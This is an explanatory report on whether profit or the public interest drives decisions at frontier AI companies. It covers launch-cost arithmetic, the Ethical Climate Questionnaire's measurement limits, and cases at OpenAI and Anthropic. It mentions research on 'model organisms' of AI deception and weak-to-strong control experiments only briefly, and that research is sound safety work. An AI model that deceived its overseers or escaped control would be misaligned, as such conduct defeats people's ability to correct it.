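# Public interest and profit in technology company decisions: what employees perceive and how it affects AI safety culture

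## What it means for profit or the public interest to drive a decision

Some employees think their company's managers first consider how a decision will affect customers and anyone else it touches, while others think managers first consider how much it will earn. At a technology company, these decisions include when to launch a product and how long to test it beforehand. Employees' perceptions matter most where a mistake could hurt many people, which is one reason to study them at frontier AI companies, the firms that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI.

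Researchers can learn what employees think drives decisions by asking whether the effects on customers and the public are a primary concern where they work, and whether people there view decisions mainly in terms of their contribution to profit. Both questions follow items in the Ethical Climate Questionnaire (ECQ), a survey that the management scholars Bart Victor and John Cullen devised in the 1980s.

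Whether profit drives a company's decisions and whether the public interest does are separate questions, and an employee can sensibly answer yes to both. A maker of child car seats that wins customers through crash-test results may care a great deal about children and about sales, and its staff may rarely see the two conflict. An employee can also answer no to both, because neither has much influence in a laboratory that always pursues the most exciting science or a firm run on its founder's whims. So if staff report that profit counts heavily at their company, we still don't know how much the public interest counts there.

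### A launch decision in numbers

Profit and the public interest diverge because of externalities, which are costs or benefits of a decision that fall on people other than the one who makes it.

Suppose a company has a product ready, and its engineers ask for three more months of testing. The delay would cost the company $50 million in lost sales but make a serious accident less likely. Suppose the accident would do $2 billion of harm to the public, and the extra testing would cut its probability from 12% to 2%. Expected harm is the size of a harm multiplied by its probability, so the testing would reduce expected harm to the public by $200 million. It would also reduce the company's own expected losses from repairs and departing customers by $20 million.

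A company that counts only its own money compares the $20 million it would lose by launching now with the $50 million in sales it would lose by waiting. It launches, because that leaves it $30 million better off. If it counts everyone's losses, it waits, because the delay prevents $220 million of harm and costs $50 million, a net gain of $170 million. The $200 million of harm that falls on others is an externality, a loss as real as the lost sales but missing from the company's budgets.

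If the company's own exposure were $60 million instead of $20 million, the delay would save the company $10 million more than it costs, and even a finance director with no interest in the public would order it.

| Cost of delay to the company | Harm prevented, company | Harm prevented, public | Choice by profit | Choice by public interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $50M | $20M | $200M | Launch | Wait |
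| $50M | $60M | $200M | Wait | Wait |
| $50M | $20M | $10M | Launch | Launch |

The last row shows that the public interest does not always favour caution, because delaying a product also withholds its benefits. If waiting cost users in the first case $180 million of benefit, the delay would cost $230 million in total and prevent $220 million of harm, so launching would be better overall. AI companies make this kind of argument when they point to faster cures for disease. Adding up dollars also leaves out who gets hurt and whether they agreed to the risk, which many people would want to count as part of the public interest.

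### The case that profit and safety align

On one view, the second row of the table is the usual case. A company that hurts its customers loses them, and courts make it pay for some of the damage. So on this view, any firm that looks far enough ahead will be careful out of self-interest, and employees who see a conflict between safety and profit are not looking far enough ahead.

*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) describes three incentives for AI companies to do safety research. The research can give a company a good reputation, which attracts customers and talented staff. Regulation may require it, now or soon. And some of it improves the product. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a model towards the answers that people rate highly, began as a safety technique and also made chatbots more helpful.

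Liability can change the company's decision even if courts make it pay for only part of the harm. In the first row of the table, the company already stands to lose $20 million. If courts also made it pay 15 cents for every dollar of harm to the public, it would stand to lose $50 million and would have no financial reason to hurry. At any rate above 15 cents, it would wait.

Anthropic's warnings to prospective investors show that it sees a link between harm to others and its own income. In its S-1, the document a company files with the US securities regulator before it sells shares to the public, Anthropic warned that failing to manage AI safety risks could damage its brand and results, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. It also warned that people could sue it over harm from its models, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Its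 founders presented devotion to the company's mission as a competitive advantage that helps it recruit, as Newmoney's *Οι 240.000 λέξεις της Anthropic που τρομάζουν τους επενδυτές* reports. The warnings are weak evidence of how much weight safety gets in practice, because companies going public routinely list every risk they can think of.

### Where the alignment fails

The argument needs the harm to come back to the company that caused it, and in something like proportion. Often it doesn't.

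A company's reputation suffers only for actions that outsiders can see and trace to it. Delaney and colleagues sorted 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. Thirty-one were about better use of human feedback, which has obvious commercial value. One was about "model organisms", small demonstrations of deception or other bad behaviour that researchers build to study it. None was about the dangers of AI systems interacting with one another. Delaney and colleagues did not expect companies to gain much more incentive to study those last two topics. The count omits unpublished work and can't show why a company chose one topic over another, but the pattern is roughly what one would expect if commercial usefulness influenced the choice.

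AI companies also partly share a reputation. Anthropic told investors that a serious safety incident involving any company's frontier AI could bring public backlash and sweeping regulation on the whole industry, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. Each company therefore has a stronger reason to want its rivals to be careful than to be careful itself, because it bears the full burden of its own caution but shares the benefit with competitors.

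A company can lose no more than it has, so the harm it does to others can far exceed its own losses. If a disaster that does $1 trillion of damage to others is enough to bankrupt a firm worth $1 trillion, its shareholders would lose no more in a disaster that does $20 trillion. Anthropic's own list of risks includes catastrophic and existential ones, and for harms on that scale, lawsuits and lost customers cannot bring the company's losses close to the public's.

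Competition can make delay more expensive. If a rival could take the company's customers during those three months, the delay may cost $70 million instead of $50 million, and avoiding an exposure of $60 million would no longer justify it financially. In September 2026 The Irish Times carried a New York Times report on calls by AI workers for a pause in development. Chinese start-ups had produced competitive models, so American companies might fall behind if they slowed, and the companies feared antitrust trouble if they agreed to stop together. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), a close critic of the AI companies, concluded from the filing that Anthropic would not slow down on its own. He also thought the company was playing down its willingness to bear real costs for safety. That may be natural in front of investors, but it offers little reassurance to anyone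 relying on that willingness.

Regulators can address some of this by not leaving the trade-off to the company. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission requires reactor designers to show that the expected frequency of core damage is below once in 10,000 years, and a designer may not avoid the requirement by citing the cost of delay. *Affirmative safety* (Wasil, Clymer and colleagues, 2024) proposes a similar burden of proof for developers of high-risk AI. Where no such rule applies, the decision depends on what the company itself stands to lose and how much weight its managers choose to give to other people's losses.

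Profit and safety align for a wide range of ordinary faults that customers notice and courts can set damages for. They align least for rare and very large harms, and for harms that nobody can trace to one company. These harms are a large part of what worries people about advanced AI.

### The commercial stakes at frontier AI companies

The $50 million in the example is small compared with the sums these companies now handle. Anthropic's revenue reached $16.96 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and in November it raised $81.3 billion in the largest stock-market debut on record, at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion, according to Prothom Alo's *Anthropic valued at $1.5 trillion as IPO raises record $81 billion*. OpenAI took in about $10 billion in the same quarter and has postponed its own listing until 2027, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion*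 (2026). Bloomberg attributed the revenue figure to an unnamed source and cautioned that the two companies have historically calculated revenue differently. The other three developers' AI work is done within larger listed companies. Google owns Google DeepMind, Meta develops its models itself, and xAI is part of SpaceX, which went public in June.

Models less than six months old brought in more than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the September quarter, according to Grandhi (2026), in *Anthropic IPO puts mission-first capitalism to the test*. That is roughly $1 billion a week. Delaying a new model by a week would cost less than that, because many customers would keep paying for the old one, but the figure gives a sense of the commercial pressure a safety team faces when it asks for more time. OpenAI's sales also depend on how well its new models do. They stalled in October and November, largely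 because its newest model, GPT-6.2, made a weak debut, according to people familiar with the matter cited in Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026). OpenAI ended November with annualised revenue of $50 billion, nearly 20% below its internal outlook for the quarter.

Fixed costs add to the pressure. Anthropic has made nearly $900 billion of spending commitments, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic says revenue surged 1,100% ahead of IPO* (2026), and OpenAI has signed up for around $750 billion of computing by the end of the decade. Customers can cut their use of a model from one month to the next, much faster than these companies can cut their commitments, so a slow quarter hurts them more than it would hurt a firm with low fixed costs.

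These figures show what it would cost to put the public first when its interest conflicts with profit, but they don't show that profit decides anything in particular at either company. Both are public benefit corporations, for-profit companies whose directors must by law balance shareholders' returns with a stated public benefit. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives that benefit as the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term good. *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told the Associated Press the real test comes if the public benefit "becomes costly". The first row of the table above covers that situation.

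### Culture, climate and what actually decides

Researchers who study organisations distinguish culture from climate. An organisation's culture is its shared values, habits and practices, including many that members no longer notice. Its climate is members' shared perception of how it works, including what managers expect and what gets rewarded. For example, engineers' habit of stopping a launch over a failed test without thinking to ask permission is part of their company's culture. When they say in a survey that their manager would back them for doing so, they are describing its climate.

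Ethical climate is employees' shared perception of which considerations normally decide questions of right and wrong in their organisation. Each of the two questions at the start corresponds to one type of climate. In a company-profit climate, employees see the company judging decisions by how well they serve its profit and interests, and in a social-responsibility climate, by how they affect customers and the public. One company can have a good deal of both, as the car-seat maker does.

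Safety culture is the part of culture that determines how much weight an organisation gives to safety. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose definition Wasil and colleagues quote, calls a safety culture strong when the attitudes and behaviour of people and institutions make safety "an overriding priority" and give it the attention its importance warrants. Safety climate is employees' shared perception of how much safety counts when it conflicts with other goals, such as meeting a deadline. It is narrower than ethical climate, so staff may believe that their company treats customers honestly and still expect it to release a product on schedule whatever the tests show.

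Ethical climate and safety climate are both perceptions, and perceptions can be wrong in either direction. When the company with $60 million of its own at risk postpones its launch, the staff may well conclude that managers put the public first, though the managers would have done the same without considering the public at all. In the third row, the company launches and a disappointed tester may conclude that profit drove the decision, though waiting would have cost more than all the harm it would have prevented, including the public's share.

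The motives behind real decisions are just as hard to identify. Grandhi reports that Anthropic estimated that customers who violated its policies had generated 5–7% of its revenue between January and September 2026, and that it cut them off in August. That is about $2 billion of roughly $33 billion in revenue over the nine months. An employee could take the cut-off as proof that the company gives up money for its principles. A colleague could answer that keeping those customers would have cost more through lawsuits or damage to the brand. They could not settle the disagreement from the revenue estimate alone.

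The IAEA's method for assessing nuclear plants takes account of this difficulty. Its visiting teams interview and survey staff to learn what they perceive. They also observe work and review the plant's documents and past decisions, according to Wasil and colleagues, because a plant may have a record of putting other goals ahead of safety even if all its staff believe that safety comes first.

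## How employees' perceptions are measured

Employees who fill in the Ethical Climate Questionnaire describe how people at their company make decisions. They rate 36 statements on a six-point scale from "completely false" to "completely true". The instructions are to answer according to "how it really is in your company", not how they would prefer it to be. *An Examination of the Relationship Between Ethical Work Climate and Moral Awareness* (VanSandt, 2001) reprints the full set of statements and reviews the first 14 years of research on ethical climate.

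In the 1970s, critics argued that surveys of organisational climate measured little more than whether people liked their jobs. The emphasis on description addresses this criticism. VanSandt cites a 1975 study in which Schneider and Snyder told respondents to describe their workplace and found a correlation of only 0.19 between climate and job satisfaction, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Employees can evidently enjoy their jobs even if they think their company is run only for profit.

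### The nine climates

Victor and Cullen built the questionnaire around a grid. The columns are three "ethical criteria", or standards for deciding what is right. Under egoism, people ask what serves their own side. Under benevolence, they ask what is best for everyone they are considering, and under principle, they ask what the rules require. Victor and Cullen took these criteria from moral philosophy and from psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's work on how moral reasoning develops. The rows are the levels at which people apply a criterion: the individual, the organisation (the "local" level) or the world outside it (the "cosmopolitan" level).

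| | Egoism | Benevolence | Principle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual | Self-interest | Friendship | Personal morality |
| Local | Company profit | Team interest | Company rules |
| Cosmopolitan | Efficiency | Social responsibility | Laws and professional codes |

The company profit climate is classed as egoism at the local level, because the company looks after its own interests. The social responsibility climate is classed as benevolence at the cosmopolitan level, because people consider the welfare of those outside the company. The two climates are in different rows and columns of the grid, which allows a company to have both or neither.

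Four statements belong to each climate. These are the ones for company profit and social responsibility, shortened from VanSandt's list.

| Company profit | Social responsibility |
|---|---|
| Decisions are "primarily viewed in terms of contributions to profit" | Staff must "always do what is right for the customer and public" |
| People care about the company's interests "to the exclusion of all else" | People are "actively concerned" about the interests of customers and the public |
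| Staff must "do anything to further the company's interests" | People have "a strong sense of responsibility to the outside community" |
| Work is "sub-standard only when it hurts the company's interests" | Effects on the customer and the public are "a primary concern" |

Only one of the company-profit statements mentions profit. The other three are extreme statements about the company's interests. At a company that usually, but not always, puts profit first, an honest employee might mark "to the exclusion of all else" as false, and the company's score would be too low.

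Three of the social-responsibility statements combine customers and the public. This works well enough when the two groups largely overlap, as they do for a bakery, but badly when a product pleases its buyers and endangers other people. An employee who thinks her company treats its customers very well and everyone else carelessly has no good way to respond to those three statements.

### Scoring a team

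In *Perception of the ethical climate among hospital employees*, Hrgović, Ursić and colleagues (2025) scored each answer from 0 ("completely false") to 5 ("completely true"). They added up the four answers for each climate to get a score from 0 to 20. Someone who marks all four statements "somewhat true" gives that climate a score of 12.

Suppose two teams at a technology company fill in the questionnaire. Team A averages 15 on company profit and 6 on social responsibility, while Team B averages 14 on company profit and 15 on social responsibility. A researcher who looked only at the company profit scores would find almost no difference between the teams, even though members of Team B see the public's interest as a strong influence on decisions and most members of Team A don't.

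Subtracting one score from the other would lose information too. Team B would have the same one-point difference in favour of social responsibility as a team that scores 5 for profit and 6 for social responsibility, whose members think neither consideration counts for much. Many researchers name only the "dominant" climate, the one with the highest score. On these two scores, they would label Team B a social-responsibility climate, and anyone who read only the label would miss its 14 for profit.

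Scores from different studies are often not comparable because researchers number the answers differently. VanSandt numbered them from 1 to 6, so an employee who marks all four items "somewhat true" scores 16 out of 24. The same answers score 12 out of 20 when numbered from 0 to 5. Other researchers use five answer options instead of six.

*Relation between innovative work behavior and ethical climate perceptions among nursing personnel* (Abd-Elmoghith, Mahmoud and Abdel-Azeem, 2024) surveyed 267 nurses at an Egyptian hospital. It added their answers about all the ethical climates into one total and counted 60% or more as a positive perception, which left 77.5% of the nurses with a negative one. But reporting widespread self-interest raises this total just as much as reporting concern for the public, so it is unclear what the total measures. The paper also gives an average of 21.09 for organisational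 profit on a scale that ends at 20, which can't be right.

### Whether a team agrees

A climate is a shared perception, but a team's average score doesn't show whether its members share one. If everyone on a team answers 3 to all four company-profit statements, the team's average score is 12. A team also averages 12 if half its members answer 5 to every statement and the other half answer 1. Members of the first team share a moderate view of profit's influence. On the second team, half think profit decides everything and half think it decides very little, so nobody holds the moderate view that the average suggests.

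Researchers often measure agreement on a statement with an index called r_wg:

r_wg = 1 − s²/σ²

Here s² is the variance of the team's answers, the average squared distance from their mean, and σ² is the variance expected if people picked their answers at random, with every option equally likely. For A options, σ² equals (A² − 1)/12, or about 2.92 for six options. The index is 1 when everyone gives the same answer and 0 when the answers are as spread out as random ones would be.

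On the first team every answer is 3, so s² is 0 and r_wg is 1. On the second, every answer is two points from the mean of 3, so s² is 4 and r_wg is 1 − 4/2.92, or about −0.37. A negative value means the team's answers vary more than random answers would, as happens when a team splits into two camps. Researchers usually report negative values as zero, which hides the split.

Real teams fall between these extremes. If three people in a team of ten answer 2, four answer 3 and three answer 4, the variance is 0.6 and r_wg is 0.79. Most researchers would treat that team's average as a shared climate, because a common rule of thumb is that any r_wg above 0.70 is acceptable.

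The result depends a good deal on what "random" means, though. Suppose people at this company never use the extreme answers, whatever they think, and effectively choose among 2, 3 and 4. Random answers would then have a variance of only 0.67, and the same ten people would get an r_wg of 0.10. Their apparent agreement would come mainly from avoiding strong answers. A researcher can guard against this by publishing the full spread of answers beside the index.

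In 1979, Joyce and Slocum proposed three conditions for saying that an organisation has a climate: its members agree in their perceptions, average perceptions differ between organisations, and those averages fit what is known about each organisation. Victor and Cullen found some support for all three in their 1987 study. Military personnel scored highest on rules, and university staff put more weight on independence. MBA students who worked for many different firms agreed with one another less than members of any single organisation did, as expected, because they were describing different workplaces.

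### How well the questionnaire has held up

Victor and Cullen tried a draft on 35 university staff and revised it before the first full study. They used factor analysis to check whether the statements measured the intended climates. This statistical method finds groups of statements, called factors, that people tend to answer alike. A statement's loading shows how closely it follows a factor, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (perfectly). If the grid matched how employees see their workplaces, the 36 statements would fall into nine factors of four.

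Three early surveys each found fewer than the nine ethical climates in Victor and Cullen's theory. The 1987 study found six among 146 respondents. In 1988 Victor and Cullen found five, using 872 usable questionnaires from a printing company, a savings and loan association, a manufacturing plant and a telephone company, a response rate of 74%. In *The Ethical Climate Questionnaire*, Cullen, Victor and Bronson (1993) added 10 statements to bring the total to 36, and found seven climates among 149 people at four accounting firms.

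VanSandt then gave the longer version to employees at seven workplaces, including a bank, a police department and a grocery chain. He collected 197 questionnaires and also found seven climates. In *The Polish version of the Ethical Climate Questionnaire* (2025), Wnuk, Czerw and colleagues went back to the 26 statements from 1988 and tested them on 434 employees in Poland. They dropped six statements that didn't fit and tested the other 20 on a second sample of 1,071.

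| Study | Respondents | Statements | Climates found | Company profit separate? | Social responsibility separate? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Victor and Cullen 1987 | 146 | 25 | 6 | No | No |
| Victor and Cullen 1988 | 872 | 26 | 5 | No | No |
| Cullen and colleagues | 149 | 36 | 7 | No | Yes |
| VanSandt | 197 | 36 | 7 | No | Yes, as "service" |
| Wnuk and colleagues, first sample | 434 | 26, cut to 20 | 5 | No | No |
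| Wnuk and colleagues, second sample | 1,071 | 20 | 5 | No | No |

The social-responsibility scale has fairly good support. Cullen and colleagues found it once they included enough statements about it, and VanSandt found it again. Wimbush, Shepard and Markham also found a "service" climate in the same cell of the grid in a 1990s survey of a retail chain. The company-profit scale has poor support, since none of these studies found it as a usable climate of its own. In 1993 its statements either matched no meaningful factor or made the factor they joined less reliable. VanSandt had to drop three of the four. Two of them formed a small factor, but people's answers to the two were too inconsistent for him to use it.

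With 1,167 people across the three surveys, Cullen and colleagues found strong support for the questionnaire as a measure of what individuals perceive. But they considered it "contestable" whether organisations have ethical climates, because the surveys covered only 12 organisations. VanSandt counts 11, since the MBA students were not an organisation.

The Polish study has more respondents, but they worked for many different companies, so it can't show whether people who work together perceive their company the same way. It does show that individuals' answers form consistent patterns.

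The Split hospital survey by Hrgović and colleagues, by contrast, collected 401 usable questionnaires from one large public hospital in Croatia. It scored all nine climates, and the highest median, 13, was for company rules, for laws and professional codes, and for social responsibility. Company profit had a median of 11. That is above the midpoint of 10 even though the hospital is publicly funded, which may be because three of the four profit statements would apply to any institution that protects its own interests.

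Hrgović and colleagues report a Cronbach's alpha of 0.897 for the whole questionnaire. Alpha measures how consistently people answer a set of statements, and researchers usually want at least 0.7. This figure covers 36 statements about nine supposedly different climates, so it is weak evidence that people answer the four statements about company profit consistently. Alpha also tends to rise with the number of statements, and it can rise further when people agree with whatever they read.

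### Why nine climates become five

Most studies find five climates: instrumental, caring, independence, rules, and law and code. The instrumental climate combines self-interest with company profit. Employees who say their colleagues are mostly out for themselves also tend to say that the company expects people to do anything to further its interests. Egoism at the individual level is philosophically distinct from egoism at the local (company) level, but many employees apparently don't distinguish between them.

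The choice of statements also affects which climates a study finds, because a factor analysis can't find a climate that hardly any statement describes. The 26 statements of 1988 did not include four for every climate. The list that Wnuk and colleagues translated lacks the two statements most relevant here, on viewing decisions in terms of profit and on effects on customers and the public. They also set out to confirm five climates, and compared that arrangement with simpler ones of one to four but did not test nine.

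The same word can also mean different things in different workplaces. Statements about efficiency formed a separate climate in 1987 but fell under the caring climate in 1988, and Victor and Cullen suspected that efficiency meant something different in a manufacturing plant. VanSandt observes that local climates have been especially unstable. He thinks the more likely reason is that many employees don't identify with their organisation, though he allows that the questionnaire may be at fault. Agarwal and Malloy found no local climates in their survey of 148 members of a Canadian sports federation.

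Combining company profit and personal gain in one instrumental score makes it much harder to tell whether profit or the public interest drives decisions. A high score could come from a company that puts earnings first, even if its employees are devoted colleagues, or from one where employees chase bonuses but management gives little weight to earnings.

The shortened Polish version is even less useful. Of its four instrumental statements, two are about self-interest, one is about the lack of room for personal morals, and only one is about the company's interests. It has no statement about the public. Wnuk and colleagues started with one, on doing right by customers and the public, but it had a loading of −0.004 on the caring climate, where it was meant to belong. Whether employees thought the company looked after its own people was thus almost unrelated to their answers about outsiders, which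 is a good reason to measure social responsibility separately.

So a researcher interested in these two climates has to use the longer questionnaire and report the two scores separately, noting that the profit score is less reliable. It would also be sensible to report the answers to the single statement about profit.

### Departments and the word "company"

A company can have several ethical climates at once. Weber (1995), in *Influences Upon Organizational Ethical Subclimates*, tested whether a department's ethical climate depends on its task and on the people it deals with. According to VanSandt, Weber surveyed 167 employees of a large financial institution in the American Midwest, from departments that did its core work, dealt with outsiders, or shielded the core from disruption. Most of his predictions about the climate in each kind of department were correct.

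Later results are mixed. Wimbush and colleagues surveyed 639 employees of a retail chain and found no significant difference in instrumental climate between its stores, credit department and central office. Malički, Katavić and colleagues (2017) surveyed staff at three University of Split schools for *Perceptions of Ethical Climate and Research Pressures in Different Faculties* and received 294 responses. Laws and professional codes scored highest at the engineering and humanities schools, while self-interest scored highest at the medical school. But average scores differed little between the schools for the company's interests (9.9 to 10.4) and the interests of outsiders (11.1 to 11.8).

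At the Split hospital, nurses gave social responsibility a median score of 13 and doctors gave it 12, and staff outside intensive care scored it higher than staff inside. Scores for company profit did not differ significantly by profession or ward. The hospital study included 45 such comparisons and counted a result as significant if it had less than a 5% probability of arising by chance. About two of the 45 would pass that test even if no groups differed. Twelve passed, so some of the differences are probably real, but the intensive-care result alone would be weak evidence.

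A company-wide average can hide the views of a small but important group. Suppose 900 people in product and sales each give their company 14 for social responsibility, and 100 people in its safety and security teams each give it 6. The average is 13.2, which looks healthy even though the people whose job is to look for harm rate the company much lower. They may be wrong, but a board would want to know about their concerns.

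The ECQ's wording makes such differences harder to interpret, because nearly all the statements are about "this company". An engineer might answer with her own team in mind, or the chief executive's last speech. Two members of a team may give different answers because they see the same behaviour differently or because they are thinking of different groups. At Google DeepMind, "this company" could mean the laboratory or Google, and at xAI it could now mean SpaceX.

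Researchers can replace "company" with "team", and Weber asked people about their own group's decisions. The right word depends on who makes the decision. A team may decide how thoroughly to test a feature, but it rarely decides when the company will launch a product. Its members could truthfully report that the team puts the public first while the company puts profit first. Using both versions of a statement would reveal this difference but make the survey longer.

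### Polite answers and missing ones

People like to make themselves and their employers look good, which survey researchers call social desirability bias. In a trial run, Weber noticed that people tended to choose answers near one end of the scale or the other. For the main survey, he had respondents pick and rank the seven statements that best described how their group made decisions, which prevented them from giving every flattering statement the highest rating.

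Ranking shows only which statements describe a group better than others. A team that scores 14 on company profit and 15 on social responsibility might rank the statements in the same order as a team that scores 5 and 6. A researcher could not then distinguish people who see both considerations as powerful from people who see neither as important.

To keep participants from guessing what he was studying, VanSandt told them only that he was looking into how organisations make decisions, and he showed them scenes from a film about a corporate takeover before handing out the ECQ. He also put the statements in five orders, in case early ones influenced the answers to later ones. But he recruited people through a memorandum endorsed by someone in authority at each workplace, which may have made some of them cautious.

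At the hospital, Hrgović and colleagues collected paper questionnaires in closed boxes and did not record the IP addresses of people who answered online. They still list social desirability bias as a limitation. Anonymity is harder to promise in a small team, where a manager who sees four sets of answers may well guess who wrote a critical one.

A low response rate can distort a survey as much as polite answers can. Of the hospital's 3,655 employees, 547 (about 15%) returned a questionnaire. Hrgović and colleagues removed the incomplete ones, which left 401, or 11% of the staff. If contented employees were more likely to respond than disillusioned ones, or the reverse, the scores would be biased by an amount that nobody can calculate from the answers alone.

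### Other questionnaires

In 1998, Treviño, Butterfield and McCabe surveyed 318 graduates of two American colleges with the Ethical Climate Questionnaire (ECQ) and a new questionnaire on ethical culture, which includes leadership and rewards. A factor analysis found 10 factors, and none combined statements from both questionnaires, which suggests that employees distinguish ethical climate from ethical culture. Treviño and colleagues still saw a large overlap between the two. VanSandt objected that the graduates presumably worked for many employers, so their answers could not show what people in any one organisation shared.

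Some questionnaires are made for a particular setting. Malički and colleagues also gave a survey of research climate and pressures on integrity to 70 junior researchers at the same three schools in Split. Overall scores on that survey did not differ significantly between schools, although the medical school's ECQ results had differed from the others'. The two findings don't necessarily contradict each other, because the surveys covered different people and 70 is a small number to divide among three schools. Grobler (2016), in *An adapted measure of ethical climate in organisations*, analysed the ECQ to develop a distinct set of climates for South Africa.

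*Conceptualizing and Measuring Ethical Work Climate* (2010) describes the three studies behind the Ethical Climate Index. The third found the index reliable and able to predict ethical and unethical behaviour. Its 36 statements cover whether people notice moral issues, how they judge them, whether they give moral values priority, and whether they do what they think is right. The index may suit a company that wants to know how well its staff handle moral problems in general. But none of these topics separates the company's profit from the public's interest, so an employee could complete the index without revealing which she thinks comes first.

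## How employees infer what drives their company's decisions

Most employees who describe how their company makes decisions have never been present for an important one. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) reports that senior decision-makers at these companies, such as chief executives, chief scientists and safety committees, decide whether to release a model. Other employees learn the outcome and perhaps an official explanation.

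Employees can seldom learn much about what drives a decision from management's explanation of it, because managers have good reason to cite the public good even when they put profit first. Employees can learn more from what the company does, especially when it has to choose between profit and the public good.

### How much one event should change a belief

Bayes' rule is a formula for how much a piece of evidence should change a belief. Suppose an engineer wonders whether her company is public-first, meaning that its managers usually choose the public interest when it conflicts with profit, or profit-first, meaning that they usually choose profit. She starts by giving each possibility a probability of 0.5, which is called her prior.

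The company then postpones a launch for more testing, and she knows that the delay will cost it far more than it saves. She thinks a public-first company would do this with a probability of 0.6. The figure isn't higher because waiting also keeps a useful product from the public. She gives a profit-first company a probability of 0.15, since its managers might misjudge the cost or worry about a regulator. Bayes' rule then gives

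P(public-first | delay) = (0.6 × 0.5) / (0.6 × 0.5 + 0.15 × 0.5) = 0.8

The same calculation works for other events.

| What she sees | Probability at a public-first company | Probability at a profit-first company | Her belief that the company is public-first, starting from 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A costly delay | 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.80 |
| No delay, though engineers asked for one | 0.40 | 0.85 | 0.32 |
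| A mission statement about serving humanity | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.51 |
| A delay that also protects profit | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.51 |

How much an observation should shift the employee's view depends on the ratio between the two probabilities, called the likelihood ratio. The costly delay is four times as likely at a public-first company, so it turns even odds into odds of four to one that the company is public-first. The mission statement has a ratio of only 1.06, because almost any company would publish one. She learns just as little from the delay in the last row, or from the earlier delay at the company with $60 million of its own at stake.

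The probabilities are the engineer's own guesses, and few people do this arithmetic at work. But the rule shows why it is useful to ask how likely the same event would have been if the company had the opposite priorities. It also shows why the cost managers expected matters more than the cost they paid. If they thought a delay would be cheap and it turned out to be ruinous, the delay is weak evidence that they were willing to make sacrifices.

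Employees can apply the same reasoning to many kinds of events, from colleagues' resignations to advertising in ChatGPT. Four cases from OpenAI and Anthropic show how hard it can be to estimate the probabilities.

### OpenAI's promise of computing power

A company's budget shows what it is willing to give up, since two teams can't use the same chips at the same time. In July 2023 OpenAI announced a "superalignment" team to look for ways to control AI systems more intelligent than all humans combined. It promised the effort "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". Compute is the processing power used to train and run AI models.

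*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) reports that, according to six people familiar with the team's work, the team never received anything close to that amount. They also said OpenAI's leaders routinely rejected its requests for extra chips between quarterly budgets. The team did publish some research, including experiments in which a weaker model controlled a stronger one, but one source said the shortage had held back its more ambitious ideas.

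Jan Leike, who led the team with OpenAI's chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, resigned in May 2024, two days after the company announced Sutskever's departure. He wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes struggled to get compute. OpenAI then disbanded the team and reassigned its remaining members, about 25 people. Fortune (2024) reported in August that more safety researchers had left.

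The reading least favourable to OpenAI is that it made the promise when it wanted to look serious about safety, then gave the chips to its products. The company's defenders could argue that the wording was ambiguous. One of Kahn's sources said nobody had settled whether OpenAI meant 20% each year, 5% each year, or 1–2% for three years with most of the compute in the fourth. daily.dev's *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here's what OpenAI actually spent* summarises an investigation by The New Yorker that put the team's share at 1–2%. If that figure uses the same total as the pledge, OpenAI could have been on schedule under the last interpretation. But it disbanded the team in its first year, long before most of the compute would have been due.

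OpenAI's leaders may also have changed their minds about which research would help. Chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman answered Leike by calling for "a very tight feedback loop, rigorous testing". Kahn took this as a shift from theoretical work on future models towards testing models under development. If Altman and Brockman believed testing would prevent more harm, they could have moved chips away from Leike's team for the public's sake.

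Office politics may also explain some of the team's shortage of compute. In November 2023 Sutskever voted with other board members to fire Altman, who soon returned after a staff revolt. Five of Kahn's sources said the team had more trouble getting compute after that, and sources also said it had lost the only member with enough influence to argue for its share. Another source said the problems had existed from the start. If the five are right, part of the shortage came from a power struggle and is weak evidence of how the company views profit or the public interest.

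OpenAI's allocation records would help separate these explanations. If its leaders rejected other research teams' requests just as often, chips may simply have been scarce. If they approved product teams' requests while rejecting superalignment's, Leike's account would look much stronger. Records from after May 2024 would also show whether other safety work received the missing compute. Few employees can see such records, and without them even the team's own members know mainly about the requests they made themselves.

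### Anthropic's rewritten safety framework

Employees can also compare a company's written commitments with what it does once keeping them becomes expensive. In September 2023, Anthropic introduced its Responsible Scaling Policy, a safety framework. Such frameworks are a company's published rules on which safeguards it needs for which AI capabilities before it continues training or release. PC Gamer reports that Anthropic wrote that the policy "implicitly" required it to pause training temporarily if its models outgrew its ability to follow the necessary safety procedures. In February 2026, Anthropic published a new version without the commitment to pause.

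In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) said that it often could not tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high either. It had hoped that evidence from its thresholds would persuade governments and other companies to act, but governments had moved slowly. It also doubted that one company could implement the strictest safeguards alone. The research organisation RAND had described its highest standard for protecting models from theft as "currently not possible". According to Semafor, an Anthropic executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

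The new version separates Anthropic's own plans, which don't depend on what its rivals do, from its recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic also sets nonbinding public safety goals, grades itself on them, and publishes a report on its models' risks every three to six months. Outside experts must review the report in some circumstances. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by an AI governance research group, notes that Anthropic turned some planned safeguards into industry recommendations but did not lower any existing ones.

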